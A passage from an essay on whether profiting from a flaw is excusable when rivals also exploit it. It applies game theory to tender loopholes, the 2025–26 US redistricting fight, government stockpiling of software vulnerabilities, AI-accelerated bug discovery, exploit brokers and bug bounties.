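People who profit from a flaw often defend themselves with two claims, that stopping alone would help nobody and that it would put them at too great a disadvantage to rivals who carried on. Firms make these claims about tax loopholes, political parties about electoral maps, and governments about the software vulnerabilities they stockpile.

In the refund scheme, the first claim is false. Even if every other member draws the 600, a member who stops saves the scheme 900 a year, because each member's refunds cost the scheme the same however many others are drawing them. The first claim is more plausible when a flaw gives one competitor an edge over another. If two firms bid for public contracts and both exploit a gap in the tender rules, the one that stops may lose its contracts to the other, and the public pays as much as before.

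### Hobbes on going first

Hobbes accepted a version of the defence. In the chapter of *Leviathan* where he answers the Foole, he says that the laws of nature always oblige a person in conscience to want them to take effect, but that he has to act on them only where he has enough security that others will too. Someone who kept all his promises where nobody else did would "make himself a prey to others" and ruin himself.

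This excuses less than it may seem to. Hobbes is talking about ruin, and a firm whose profits would fall from 102 million to 100 million isn't facing ruin. He also says that a man who has enough security and still breaks the laws is seeking war. And if the laws bind the will even when they don't bind action, a firm is already breaking them if it is secretly glad that its rival's cheating gives it an excuse. It ought to be looking for a way for both of them to stop.

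### Two games

The strength of the defence depends on what each firm would do if it knew the other had stopped. Call the firms Arden and Brook. The table gives their yearly profits in millions, with Arden's first.

| | Brook holds back | Brook uses the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Arden holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 6 |
| Arden uses the gap | 6, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Restraint costs Arden 2 whether or not Brook holds back. Arden would use the gap even if Brook stopped, and would make more money than it does now, though it may say that it uses the gap only because Brook does.

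Now suppose that if only one firm uses the gap, it faces an inquiry that costs it 3, but if both use it, nobody investigates because the practice looks normal.

| | Brook holds back | Brook uses the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Arden holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Arden uses the gap | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755). Hunters can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts, but each is tempted to leave when a hare runs past. Arden now prefers to do the same as Brook, whether that is holding back or using the gap. If *p* is the chance that Brook will hold back, Arden expects 4*p* from holding back and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from using the gap, so holding back is better when *p* is above two-thirds.

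In the stag hunt, Arden can honestly say that it is only waiting for Brook to stop. But it should tell Brook so, since Brook may be waiting too, and a public promise or an exchange of records might be enough to get both to stop. Arden's excuse becomes weaker if it never asks.

In the prisoner's dilemma, talking isn't enough, so the firms have to change the payoffs. Each could deposit 3 with a third party, who would keep the money if that firm used the gap while the other held back. This would turn the first table into the second. If the third party instead gave the forfeited 3 to the firm that had held back, that firm would end up with 3 rather than 0, and each firm would do better by holding back, whatever the other did. Arden could also ask the public body to close the gap. These steps cost little compared with giving up the contracts, so even a firm that can't afford to stop alone has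 no good excuse for refusing a fair offer to stop together.

Neither table includes the public. Two shops that want to keep their prices high are also in a prisoner's dilemma, but as Heath argues, everyone else is better off if the shops fail to cooperate.

### Doing one's share when others don't

Liam Murphy, in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), argued that people who do their fair share of good need not do more because others do less. If 100 people each owe 100 towards a flood wall and half refuse to pay, the rest still owe 100 each, not 200. But if two strangers could each easily save one of two drowning children and one stranger walks away, the view seems to have the uncomfortable consequence that the other may go home after saving only one child.

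Even if Murphy is right, he has shown only that other people's failures don't increase a person's share. They don't reduce it either, so someone who refuses to pay her 100 because her neighbours haven't paid needs another argument. Murphy was also writing about the duty to do good, whereas someone who exploits a flaw usually takes something from other people.

His view helps Arden more if Brook's conduct has made restraint more demanding, but whether it has depends on what restraint is compared with. Restraint costs Arden 2 compared with using the gap, whatever Brook does. But if Arden holds back while Brook cheats, Arden earns 4 less than it would if both firms held back. Arden can reasonably complain about that loss, and using the gap recovers 2 of it at the expense of Brook, which caused the loss. Arden would have a much weaker case for recovering the money from taxpayers, who have done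 it no wrong.

In *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000), G. A. Cohen put a similar question to wealthy people who believe in equality. They think the system that made them rich is unjust, yet they keep the money. A gift of 10,000 divided among ten poor families would give each family 1,000, whether or not other rich people gave anything. This counts against the possible defence that anything they gave away would be too little to matter.

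A better answer is that people can lose more by giving alone than by giving together. Suppose a family gives away a third of its income while its neighbours keep theirs. It may have to leave its home, because the neighbours' incomes determine what houses there cost. If they all gave away a third, prices would fall and the family might be able to stay. The family can therefore consistently vote for a tax that it doesn't pay voluntarily. This justifies keeping enough money to stay in the house, but not keeping money for luxuries such as a yacht.

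### Campaigning against a flaw while profiting from it

People often call a firm like Arden a hypocrite, but the word covers several different faults. Arden is inconsistent if it says that no firm should use the gap and then uses it, but it can consistently argue that the rules should close the gap to everyone and use it until they do. It is a hypocrite if it pretends to want a reform that it hopes will fail, or if it condemns Brook for what it excuses in itself. The best evidence of whether Arden wants the reform is what it does when the reform has a real chance of passing.

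A sincere and consistent campaigner may still lose credibility by using the gap. Suppose half of the firms that call for reform mean it, and that 30% of the sincere ones and 90% of the insincere ones go on using the gap. Someone who sees a campaigning firm use it should lower their estimate of the chance that the firm is sincere from 50% to 25%. If the firm holds back, the estimate should rise to about 88%. So a campaigner who needs to persuade people may be better off giving up the gain, even if this does nothing to stop her rivals.

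### Congressional maps in 2025 and 2026

Both main American parties have used this defence in their fight over electoral districts. States normally redraw the districts for the House of Representatives once a decade, after the census. In many states the legislature draws them, and the party in control can choose boundaries that favour it, a practice called gerrymandering.

Suppose a state has five districts of 100 voters each, and 300 voters support one party. If each district has 60 of those supporters, the party wins all five seats. But if its opponents draw a map that packs 153 of them into two districts, the party has only 49 in each of the other three and wins two seats. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled that federal courts could not hear complaints about purely partisan maps, though they can strike down maps that sort voters by race.

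In the summer of 2025, President Trump urged Texas Republicans to redraw their congressional map early, and in August the state adopted one designed to gain the party five seats. An independent commission draws California's districts, so Democratic leaders there asked voters to set its map aside until after the 2030 census. Governor Gavin Newsom had first offered to hold off if other states did the same. In November, 64% of voters approved the measure, Proposition 50, which targeted five Republican seats. Other states followed with new maps of their own.

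| State | Intended gain | What happened to the map |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Republicans, 5 | Used in 2026 |
| California | Democrats, 5 | Used in 2026 |
| Missouri | Republicans, 1 | Courts kept it out of the 2026 election, and voters then rejected it |
| North Carolina | Republicans, 1 | Used in 2026 |
| Ohio | Republicans, 2 | Used in 2026; state law required a new map |
| Utah | Democrats, 1 | A court imposed it after finding that the legislature's maps broke state law |
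| Virginia | Democrats, 4 | Voters approved it, but the state's Supreme Court struck down the vote |
| Florida | Republicans, 4 | Used in 2026 |
| Alabama, Louisiana, Tennessee | Republicans, 1 each | Used in 2026 |

A federal court found in November 2025 that the Texas map was an illegal racial gerrymander, but the US Supreme Court let the state use it and also refused to block California's map. In April 2026, the Supreme Court's decision in *Louisiana v. Callais* weakened the Voting Rights Act's protection of majority-Black districts, and Southern legislatures then broke up several of them. Virginia's legislature had to pass its amendment twice, with an election between the two votes. The Virginia court ruled 4–3 that the first vote came too late, because early voting in that election had already begun.

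Some politicians refused to gerrymander. In December 2025, 21 Republicans in the Indiana Senate joined all ten Democrats to reject a map that would have helped the Republican Party. Most of those Republicans who sought renomination the following year lost. In Maryland, the Democratic president of the state Senate refused to hold a vote on a map designed to flip the state's only Republican seat.

#### Did the new maps work?

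Democrats won the House in November 2026 with at least 257 of its 435 seats. Bisognano (2026) says in *Election Shows that Democrats Destroyed Trump's Gerrymandering Scheme* that Republicans had drawn maps to win up to 16 more seats but made no new gains in any of the states concerned. Bisognano is president of the National Democratic Redistricting Committee, which organised much of the response. He compares the results with the seats each party held before, but measuring a map's effect requires comparing them with the results the old map would have produced in the same election.

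By that measure, the Republican maps did help. Rakich (2026) estimates in *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?* that Republicans won several more seats than they would have under the 2024 maps. The New York Times put the gain at four to seven seats, according to Shorman in *Voting rights, anti-gerrymandering bills on Dem's to-do list*. Before the vote, the Harvard political scientist Kosuke Imai predicted to Cameron (2026), in *Why Republican redistricting flopped*, that the party would do worse without redistricting.

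A gerrymander can backfire, because a party that spreads its supporters over more districts has a smaller majority in each. In the five-district example, a party with 60 supporters in each district loses every seat if 11 in each switch sides. Something like this may have happened in North Carolina, where Republicans moved Democratic-leaning areas into a seat they held in order to win the one next door. They won neither, and lost their own by fewer than 300 votes. But RedState's *The 'Dummymanders Hurt Republicans' Narrative Takes Another Hit* (2026), a conservative commentary, quotes Rakich's finding that if the Democrats' margins had been five points smaller, Republicans would have won 10 of the state's 14 seats. Parties are therefore still tempted to gerrymander, even though it did not save the majority in this election.

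#### The arguments on both sides

Defenders of the Democratic maps argue that if only Republicans gerrymander, they can control the House, and so pass national laws, without winning most of the votes. *Democrats Won. Democracy Still Hasn't* (2026), in the left-leaning *New Republic*, calls gerrymandering a scourge but defends California's map as a reaction to Republican ones. It points out that most Texas voters backed Democrats in 2026, yet the party won only 14 of the state's 38 seats.

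Republicans have similar arguments. Democrats had drawn maps in their own favour in states such as Illinois long before 2025, and nothing in federal law forbids a legislature to redraw early. NPR's *Republicans tried to gerrymander their way out of big congressional losses* (2026) reports that Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida was among the Republicans who said after the election that their party would have done worse without new maps. That may be true, but it shows only that the maps helped the party. The complaint about Illinois is a better justification because it appeals to the same principle as California's.

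Each side can claim to be responding to the other by choosing when the story begins. Democrats usually start with Texas in 2025 or the Republican maps drawn after the 2010 census, while Republicans usually start with older Democratic maps. A lopsided result doesn't settle who is to blame either, since even an independent commission's map can produce one. In 2024, California Republicans won nearly two-fifths of the vote but only 9 of 52 seats on a map drawn by the state's independent commission.

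Retaliation also harms people who had no part in the original offence. Suppose two states have 50 seats each. The first votes 60–40 Republican and the second 60–40 Democratic, and fair maps give the larger party 30 seats in each.

| | Republican seats | Democratic seats | Seats the minority party holds in each state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both maps fair | 50 | 50 | 20 and 20 |
| First state redraws | 60 | 40 | 10 and 20 |
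| Both states redraw | 50 | 50 | 10 and 10 |

If the second state retaliates, it restores the balance in the House, but its own Republican voters lose half their seats because of what politicians in another state did. A Californian Republican could fairly object that she never voted for the Texas map. A Democrat could answer that an unbalanced House would affect every voter, including Californians. Both harms are real, and whether the state should retaliate depends on how much national control should matter compared with local representation.

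Retaliation is easier to defend if it only offsets what the other side has gained. On paper California's five seats matched Texas's five, but the parties would find it hard to agree on what counts as an equal balance nationally. The Downballot's *Trump's redistricting wars are not over yet*, written from the Democratic side, says Trump would have carried 234 of the 435 districts used in 2026, up from 230 on the 2024 maps. It urges Democrats to keep redrawing until the parties are level, and then to end gerrymandering permanently. But Trump won slightly more votes than his opponent in 2024, and Democratic voters are concentrated in cities, so even neutral maps might have put him ahead in more than half the districts.

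#### Promising a ban

Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrats' choice for next Speaker, says the House will pass a ban on partisan and mid-decade gerrymandering in 2027. He also told an interviewer that his party would not "unilaterally disarm" if Republicans kept redrawing maps. These positions are consistent because the ban he is asking for would bind both parties.

The promise is harder to judge. Shorman explains that Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, four short of the number needed to end a filibuster, and that Trump could veto the bill. A representative can therefore vote for the ban without expecting to give anything up. Republicans' votes to block earlier bills against gerrymandering are also hard to interpret, because those bills made other changes to election law that Republicans opposed. A party would provide better evidence by giving up a map it could have used, as the Indiana senators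 did.

Experts disagree about what will happen next. Political scientist Mark Jones told Lee (2026), in *What Democrats’ Sweeping Midterm Wins Could Mean for the Redistricting Battle*, that he expects Democrats to try to return to the old norms because their large victory has made new maps less urgent. But Maryland voters have approved an amendment that will make redrawing the state's districts easier, according to Boston 25 News' *Trump-backed Republican redistricting sought a midterm edge. It didn't work*. Stanton (2026), in *Four States May Redraw Their Congressional Maps After Midterm Blue Tsunami*, lists Maryland, Mississippi, New York and Wisconsin as states that could redraw their maps before 2028.

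### Commitments that wait for others

A party that won't stop alone can still commit to stopping once enough others make the same commitment. The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact works this way. An American presidential candidate needs 270 of 538 electoral votes, and nearly every state gives all of its votes to whoever wins there, so a candidate can lose the national vote and become president. The compact's members consider this a flaw, though supporters of the system consider it a proper feature of a federation. The members have agreed to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national vote, but only once states with at least 270 votes have joined. In April 2024, Maine became the seventeenth state to join, alongside the District of Columbia, which brought the total to 209, 61 short of the threshold.

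The threshold removes the risk of going first. If California had followed the compact's rule alone in 2024, it would have given its 54 electoral votes to Trump, who had won the national vote but lost the state, while Republican states would have promised nothing in return. Until enough states join, signing doesn't change how a state awards its electoral votes, so it is weak evidence of what the state will do once the rule takes effect. The compact partly addresses this problem by delaying any withdrawal made in the last six months of a presidential term until after the next president has qualified for office.

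A similar agreement on redistricting would have to count Democratic and Republican states separately. If it took effect once states with a total of 200 House seats had joined, and only Democratic states had done so, Democrats would give up their gerrymanders while Republicans kept theirs. Texas and California might instead agree that each will adopt a neutral map if the other does so in the same year.

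The condition also needs careful wording. Jeffries has reserved the right to drop his pledge if more Republican states redraw their maps, and The Downballot counts at most ten that still could. Even if each independently had only a 10% chance of doing so, at least one probably would, and that alone could release every Democratic state from its restraint. A promise to offset only the seats that the other side gained would be less fragile.

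### When a promise to stop later is credible

Suppose Arden promises to stop next year if Brook does. Next year comes, Brook has stopped, and Arden has to decide whether to keep its word. Let *g* be the extra profit it would make that year by breaking its promise, and *P* any penalty for doing so. Brook would then start using the gap again, which would cost Arden *v* in every later year. With the future discounted by a factor *B* a year, as in the refund scheme, those later losses are worth *vB*/(1 − *B*) to Arden today. The promise is credible if

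*P* + *vB*/(1 − *B*) ≥ *g*.

In the first table, Arden would gain 2 by breaking its promise, earning 6 instead of 4. After that it would lose 2 a year, earning 2 instead of 4.

| Discount factor *B* | Present value of Brook's future restraint | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 2 | none |
| 0.9 | 18 | none |

A firm that expects to compete with Brook for many years can therefore make a credible promise without a deposit. A politician who expects to leave office after the next election may be closer to the case in the first row. As in the refund scheme, a low chance of detection would weaken the deterrent. But in the stag hunt, Arden would lose 1 immediately by breaking its promise, so the promise is credible without a penalty or many years of competition ahead.

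Putting off the date doesn't make a promise more credible. If Arden would break its promise this year when Brook is already holding back, it will face the same choice in five years unless the gains or penalties have changed or someone else makes the decision.

Under Proposition 50, the commission will get its power back after the 2030 census unless voters approve another amendment, so the legislators who would gain from keeping the Democratic map can't extend it by themselves. That makes the promise to stop more credible than a party leader's speech. But voters had also given the commission its power through a constitutional amendment, and they still agreed to set its map aside when Texas redrew its own.

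## What happens when the finder of a software flaw can use it, sell it or report it?

Governments that search for software vulnerabilities face much the same choice as Arden and Brook, except that the governments can't see what each other is doing. An intelligence agency that finds a flaw in a popular program can tell the company that makes it, which protects every user, including the agency's rivals. Or it can stockpile the flaw, keeping it secret to break into other people's computers later. Until the agency uses the flaw, stockpiling leaves the public as exposed as abstaining does. A private finder can also sell what she knows.

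### The stockpiling game

*Would a 'Cyber Warrior' Protect Us?* (Moore, Friedman and Procaccia, 2010) models the choice between stockpiling a flaw and disclosing it as a game between two rival states that use the same software. State 1 finds a given flaw first with probability *p*, and state 2 with probability 1 − *p*. The other state may then find it too, with probability *p* if it is state 1 and 1 − *p* if it is state 2. Each state has to choose without knowing whether its rival already has the flaw. If either state discloses it, the software's maker repairs it at once and both states receive a payoff of 0.

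A state that alone holds the flaw gains an advantage worth 1, and its rival loses 1. An open flaw also exposes both countries to criminals, which harms each public by *d*, a number between 0 and 1. The sole holder therefore gets 1 − *d* and the rival gets −(1 + *d*). Together they are 2*d* worse off than if someone had disclosed the flaw, because one state's gain is the other's loss. If both hold it, the advantages cancel and each gets −*d*.

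Suppose state 1 stockpiles and state 2 discloses. State 1 becomes the sole holder only if it finds the flaw first and state 2 then misses it, which has probability *p*². State 1's expected payoff is therefore *p*²(1 − *d*), and state 2's is −*p*²(1 + *d*). If both stockpile, nobody repairs the flaw, so each loses *d* for certain. State 1 also gains 1 with probability *p*² and loses 1 with probability (1 − *p*)², so its expected payoff is 2*p* − 1 − *d*.

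The table gives one state's payoff when the two are equally skilled, so that *p* is 0.5.

| | Any *d* | *d* = 0.2 | *d* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both disclose | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both stockpile | −*d* | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| It stockpiles and its rival discloses | (1 − *d*)/4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| It discloses and its rival stockpiles | −(1 + *d*)/4 | −0.3 | −0.4 |

When *d* is 0.2, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma, so both stockpile and end up with −0.2 when they could have had 0.

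When *d* is 0.6, a state does better to disclose if its rival stockpiles, because it loses 0.4 instead of 0.6, but it does better to stockpile if its rival discloses. The game then has two Nash equilibria in which one state discloses and the other stockpiles, and each state would prefer the other to be the one that discloses. Disclosing becomes the better response to a stockpiling rival when *d* rises above 1/3, the value at which *d* equals (1 + *d*)/4. Mutual disclosure is stable only if *d* is 1, because at any lower value a state gains by stockpiling when its rival discloses.

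If one state is more skilled, the less skilled one starts disclosing first as *d* rises. When its rival stockpiles, state 1 will also stockpile as long as *d* is below *p*/(2 − *p*). If state 1 is twice as likely as state 2 to find flaws, its limit is 1/2 and state 2's is 1/5, so only state 2 discloses when *d* is between 1/5 and 1/2. Moore and colleagues admit that this may not help much, because a state that finds few flaws has few to disclose.

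In another game, states use the flaws they keep. If two states hold the same flaw, the first to attack gains 1 at the other's expense. The model leaves out harm to the public. Under these assumptions, a state facing an aggressive rival of equal skill does better to disclose a flaw only if the rival would win more than three out of four races to attack first.

The assumption that sole possession creates no net value is questionable. A state might use secret access to stop a bombing, which benefits people in other countries too. If the rival lost only 0.3 for every 1 the holder gained, sole possession would be worth 0.7 − 2*d* to the two states together, which is positive when *d* is below 0.35. Governments that defend stockpiling usually have such uses in mind, and only they know how often those uses occur.

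### Slow repairs and other states

Moore and colleagues assume that flaws are repaired instantly, but call this unrealistic. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, point out that a defender has to build a patch, test it, ship it and wait for people to install it, while an attacker needs only a method that works. The patch can also help attackers find the flaw in unpatched computers.

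Suppose that disclosure prevents only a share *c* of the harm to the public. At *p* = 0.5, a state that discloses while its rival stockpiles will find the flaw, first or second, in three cases out of four. In those cases it still loses (1 − *c*)*d*, and in the remaining case it loses 1 + *d*. Disclosing is then better than stockpiling only if

*d* > 1/(3*c*).

If a repair prevents half the harm, the threshold above which the state discloses the flaw rises from 1/3 to 2/3. If it prevents less than a third, the state would not disclose at any level of harm within the model's range. So slow patching allows attacks and also gives states that find flaws later more reason to keep them secret.

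The world also has more than two states, and the paper counted 20 to 30 with offensive cyber units even in 2010. If each of 20 other states has an independent 5% chance of finding the same flaw, there is only a 36% chance that none of them will, which makes a stockpile less valuable. But the states also face a volunteer's dilemma, in which each would rather another state reported the flaw, since one report would protect them all.

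*EXTRUST* (Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to remove flaws that several states hold. Each state would enter descriptions of its flaws into a cryptographic system that reveals only the matches. In the game, two states that hold the same flaw have no advantage over each other and both lose *d*, so both gain if one discloses it. When two equally skilled states stockpile, half the flaws they find are held by both, and disclosing those would halve their losses.

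The system has weaknesses, some of which the paper acknowledges. Two states may describe the same flaw differently and miss the match. Each state would also learn from a match that a rival knows about the flaw, which could tempt it to use the flaw before anyone repairs it. If states have far fewer than half their flaws in common, the system will remove few of them.

### What the United States discloses

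American agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose the software flaws they find. Officials weigh a flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement and military operations against the risk of leaving it unfixed. For years the public had no official yearly count of these decisions. The *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, says agencies disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year. Of these, 29 were new and 10 were reconsidered from earlier years, so agencies do sometimes disclose flaws they had kept secret.

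The number of flaws US agencies disclose doesn't show how often they choose secrecy. The law published on GovInfo requires the Director of National Intelligence to tell Congress's intelligence committees how many flaws agencies submitted for review, but in a classified report. Disclosing 29 new flaws would mean a disclosure rate of 91% if agencies had submitted 32, but only 10% if they had submitted 290. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* adds that some flaws never enter the review.

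Even the percentage would be a poor measure of the danger, because a government could disclose nine trivial flaws for every serious one it kept and truthfully claim a rate of 90%. The appendix also says that nobody in the intelligence community records how many of the disclosed flaws the makers went on to patch. In the model, disclosing a flaw also repairs it, but in practice the government that discloses a flaw doesn't check whether it was repaired.

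The best-known case of harm from a stockpiled flaw involves EternalBlue, a tool the US National Security Agency built to exploit a flaw in Microsoft Windows. According to press reports, the agency used it for more than five years and told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that someone had stolen the tool. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. In May, the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and hospitals in England had to cancel appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for the attack.

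Reinhold and colleagues cite EternalBlue as an example of how a withheld flaw can threaten everyone, including the state that withholds it. *Auditing the Government’s Vulnerability Stockpile* (2024) also uses WannaCry and the NotPetya attack that followed in June to illustrate the competing interests at stake.

The case departs from the model in two ways. The flaw reached North Korea through theft, which the game leaves out. Even a 2% chance of theft each year adds up to almost 10% over five years, and a thief may take the whole collection at once. The repair was also far from instant, since WannaCry spread two months after the patch came out. An earlier report would have given people years to update their computers, though some still wouldn't have. This doesn't prove that the agency was wrong to keep the flaw at the start. Judging that would require knowing what it learned by using the flaw,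 which it hasn't published.

### How often does someone else find the same flaw?

The case for keeping a flaw is strongest if nobody else is likely to find it. In the basic game, equally skilled states rediscover half of each other's flaws, which is almost certainly too high. Moore and colleagues therefore also let the rediscovery rate *r* vary separately. If each state is equally likely to be first, and repair prevents a share *c* of the harm, a state facing a stockpiling rival should disclose when

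*d* > (1 − *r*) / (*c*(1 + *r*)).

| Rediscovery rate *r* | Threshold if repair is complete | Threshold if repair prevents half the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.85 | never discloses |
| 20% | 0.67 | never discloses |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 80% | 0.11 | 0.22 |

Andy Ozment found that about 8% of the Microsoft flaws he studied from 2002 to 2004 had been reported by a second finder before Microsoft made them public. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation examined more than 200 secret exploits and estimated that outsiders find and publish about 5.7% of the underlying flaws each year. In *Taking Stock* (2017), Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,300 flaws in widely used software such as Chrome, Firefox and Android, and estimated that people find 15% to 20% of flaws at least twice within a year.

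The difference matters because states can keep flaws for a long time. If the yearly rate stays constant, the chance that someone else finds a flaw within seven years is 34% at RAND's rate and between 68% and 79% at the rates in *Taking Stock*.

The two studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Ablon and Bogart's RAND study examined flaws that skilled people had chosen for breaking into systems, and such flaws may be unusually hard to find. It could also count a rediscovery only if it became public. Herr and his co-authors counted duplicates among reported flaws, many of them in projects that pay for reports and attract crowds of searchers. Some of those flaws may be so easy to find that no agency would bother to stockpile them.

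An agency deciding whether to keep a flaw would therefore be unwise to use the higher figure without adjusting it. But both studies miss the event that matters most in the game, a rival government finding the flaw and keeping it secret, so the lower figure in particular is best read as a minimum.

### Searching with AI

AI tools seem to be making rediscovery more common. In *Significant raise of reports* (2026), the Linux developer Willy Tarreau wrote that the Linux kernel's security list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. That later rose to about ten a week, with the increase made up entirely of worthless AI output. By March 2026 the list was getting five to ten reports a day, and most were correct. It was also getting duplicate reports every day from different people who had found the same bug, which he said had never happened before.

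Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* reports that the Linux kernel's founder complained in May of "enormous duplication" among people using the same tools. The kernel's documentation now warns that several researchers often report the same AI-discovered bug on the same day.

The tools for finding flaws need not be expensive. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether ten small or cheap models could rediscover flaws that AI systems had already found. Searching four times instead of once turned up roughly 12 to 20 more flaws per model. Spreading the searches across different models worked even better, because the models missed different flaws.

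None of this gives a yearly rate to compare with the 2017 estimates. *HoF-Bench* used flaws that AI was known to be able to find, so it provides little evidence about those that AI misses. Duplicate reports also come mostly from people with similar tools, and a government with better tools may still find flaws that nobody else can. Its stockpile could come to consist mainly of such flaws. But two governments that rely on similar models would probably have more flaws in common than the 2017 estimates imply.

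AI also affects how quickly people repair and attack flaws. Landolt and colleagues say that the time needed to turn a patch into a working exploit has fallen from days or weeks to hours. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, finds that the time between disclosure and actual attacks hasn't noticeably shortened. Both may be right, since attackers don't always use the exploits they could build. The evidence on attacks also relies on a US government catalogue that lists a flaw only once there is reliable evidence that someone has attacked it, so the catalogue may miss recent attacks.

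*SoK* reports that Google took a median of 50 days to fix flaws in its Chrome browser reported by outsiders from 2020 to 2023, and 36 to 45 days in 2026. When the report credited an AI system, the fix took 16 to 26 days. Those reports may have been clearer or more urgent than the rest, so AI didn't necessarily cause the difference. Landolt and colleagues note that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws before the model's public release. If a government had been keeping any of those flaws secret for its own use, the fixes made them much less useful to it.

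Projects with fewer staff are struggling. Stanley, who handles reports for several large projects that keep a flaw private for at most 90 days, describes their processes as "bursting at the seams" in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026). *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) analyses the problem as a queue. If a team can handle 40 reports a week but receives 50, its backlog grows by 10 a week and reaches 520 after a year. A new report then waits 13 weeks before anyone looks at it, which is longer than the 90-day limit.

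States have more reason to disclose a flaw when others are more likely to rediscover it, but less reason when repairs are slower. If AI raised the rediscovery rate from 8% to 50% but also meant that repairs prevented only half the harm, the threshold in the table would fall only from 0.85 to 0.67. A government that wanted its rivals to disclose more flaws would therefore benefit from paying for faster patching.

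### Selling or reporting

A private finder can often get far more by selling a flaw than by reporting it. In 2024 Crowdfense, a company that buys flaws and resells them to governments, offered $5 million to $7 million for ways of breaking into iPhones. Many software makers pay rewards, called bounties, to people who report flaws to them privately. Apple doubled its top bounty to $2 million in October 2025, and bonuses can raise it above $5 million, but most bounties are far smaller.

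These prices aren't directly comparable, because a broker at this level wants a complete and reliable method and may pay in instalments that stop if the flaw is repaired. Suppose a broker offers 1,000,000 in four equal quarterly payments, starting today, and each quarter there is a 20% chance that someone else gets the flaw repaired. The expected payout is about 738,000. If AI raised that chance to 50%, the expected payout would fall to about 469,000.

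When different people find the same flaw more often, its market price moves closer to the bounty. Waiting to report also becomes riskier, because only the first person to report a flaw gets the bounty. But fewer people may search if they expect someone else to report first.

Many finders report flaws even though selling would pay them more. For *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, Park and Thomas (2026) interviewed 36 researchers who had faced legal risks over their work and 8 professionals who support such researchers. In *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, Park and Park (2026) quote two of the hackers in that study. One turned down a buyer after "an ethical debate", although the money would have let the whole family move to a better neighbourhood. The other had no worries about the mortgage and would probably report flaws now, but 10 or 15 years earlier would have taken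 "every dollar I could get".

The second hacker's answer suggests that honesty depends partly on financial security. The interviews can't show how common either attitude is, because people who sell flaws to criminals have good reasons not to talk to researchers, and the study recruited people whose work had exposed them to legal trouble.

A finder who reports a flaw can also lose much more than the 20 in the refund scheme. Anti-hacking laws often don't distinguish an attacker from someone who tests a system in good faith. Pisaniello, Park and Thomas (2026) report in *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* that these laws lead some researchers to abandon projects, keep flaws to themselves or leave the field. One researcher described emailing people to warn them of a security incident and then having police with machine guns turn up.

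If a report carries a 1% chance of a legal dispute that costs 50,000, its expected cost rises by 500. If finders have a duty to report only when the cost is small, that increase may be enough to end the duty. An honest finder will then probably do nothing. The legal risk will affect a criminal less, because a criminal has already decided to break the law.

### What bounties do for vendors

Software vendors can profit from paying bounties for reported flaws. Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2026), in *Merchants of vulnerabilities*, model a race in which ethical and malicious hackers look for the same flaws and only the first finder gains. A bounty leads ethical hackers to search harder, which makes them more likely to find a flaw first. In the model, a bounty programme raises the vendor's expected profit whenever it is feasible.

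Suppose malicious hackers put in 60 units of effort and ethical hackers put in 40, and each group's chance of finding the flaw first equals its share of the total effort. The ethical hackers then win 40% of the time. A bounty of 100,000 raises their effort to 90 units and their chance to 60%. If an attack would cost 1,000,000, the bounty reduces the expected loss by 200,000. The vendor pays the bounty 60% of the time, at an expected cost of 60,000, so it gains 140,000 if it bears the whole loss from an attack.

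In practice, the software's users often bear much of the loss. If the vendor bore only a tenth of it, the bounty would save the vendor 20,000 but cost it 60,000, so a vendor interested only in profit wouldn't offer it. Society would still gain as long as the extra searching cost less than 200,000, because the bounty itself only moves money from the vendor to the finder. Gal-Or and colleagues explain what is best for vendors and don't claim that the bounties vendors choose are best for everyone.

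Bounties also give vendors control over what becomes public about a flaw. A vendor typically pays only if the finder reports privately and follows its rules on publication. This keeps the flaw from attackers while the vendor works on a patch, but it also keeps users from protecting themselves. Gal-Or and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Ashish Arora and others, which found that vendors patch faster once a flaw is public. A vendor that can pay finders to stay quiet without a deadline is less likely to hurry, and may use the silence to avoid fixing the flaw at all.

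In the model, vendors with bounty programmes also release software earlier, because outsiders keep looking for flaws after release. Gal-Or and colleagues stress that this holds only under the model's conditions, and that a vendor needs enough staff to check reports and ship fixes.

The model also has a mathematical error. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026), which builds on the model, notes that the hackers' chances of being first add up to slightly more than one, because the formula leaves each hacker's own effort out of the total it divides by. With ten equally hard-working hackers, each would have a one-in-nine chance instead of one in ten. The paper says that this doesn't change the direction of any of its own results, but it is a reason not to rely on the exact sizes of the effects.

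### Systems that are closed to scrutiny

Some vendors try to protect software by making it hard to examine, such as by keeping its design secret or threatening to sue people who test it. Security experts have long called this "security by obscurity" and warned against it, mostly from experience. Park and Park offer a theoretical argument against it. In their model, good hackers report the flaws they find and bad hackers exploit or sell them. Anyone can examine an open system for free, while examining a closed one takes effort or money. Bad hackers tend to gain more from a flaw, so they are more willing to examine closed systems.

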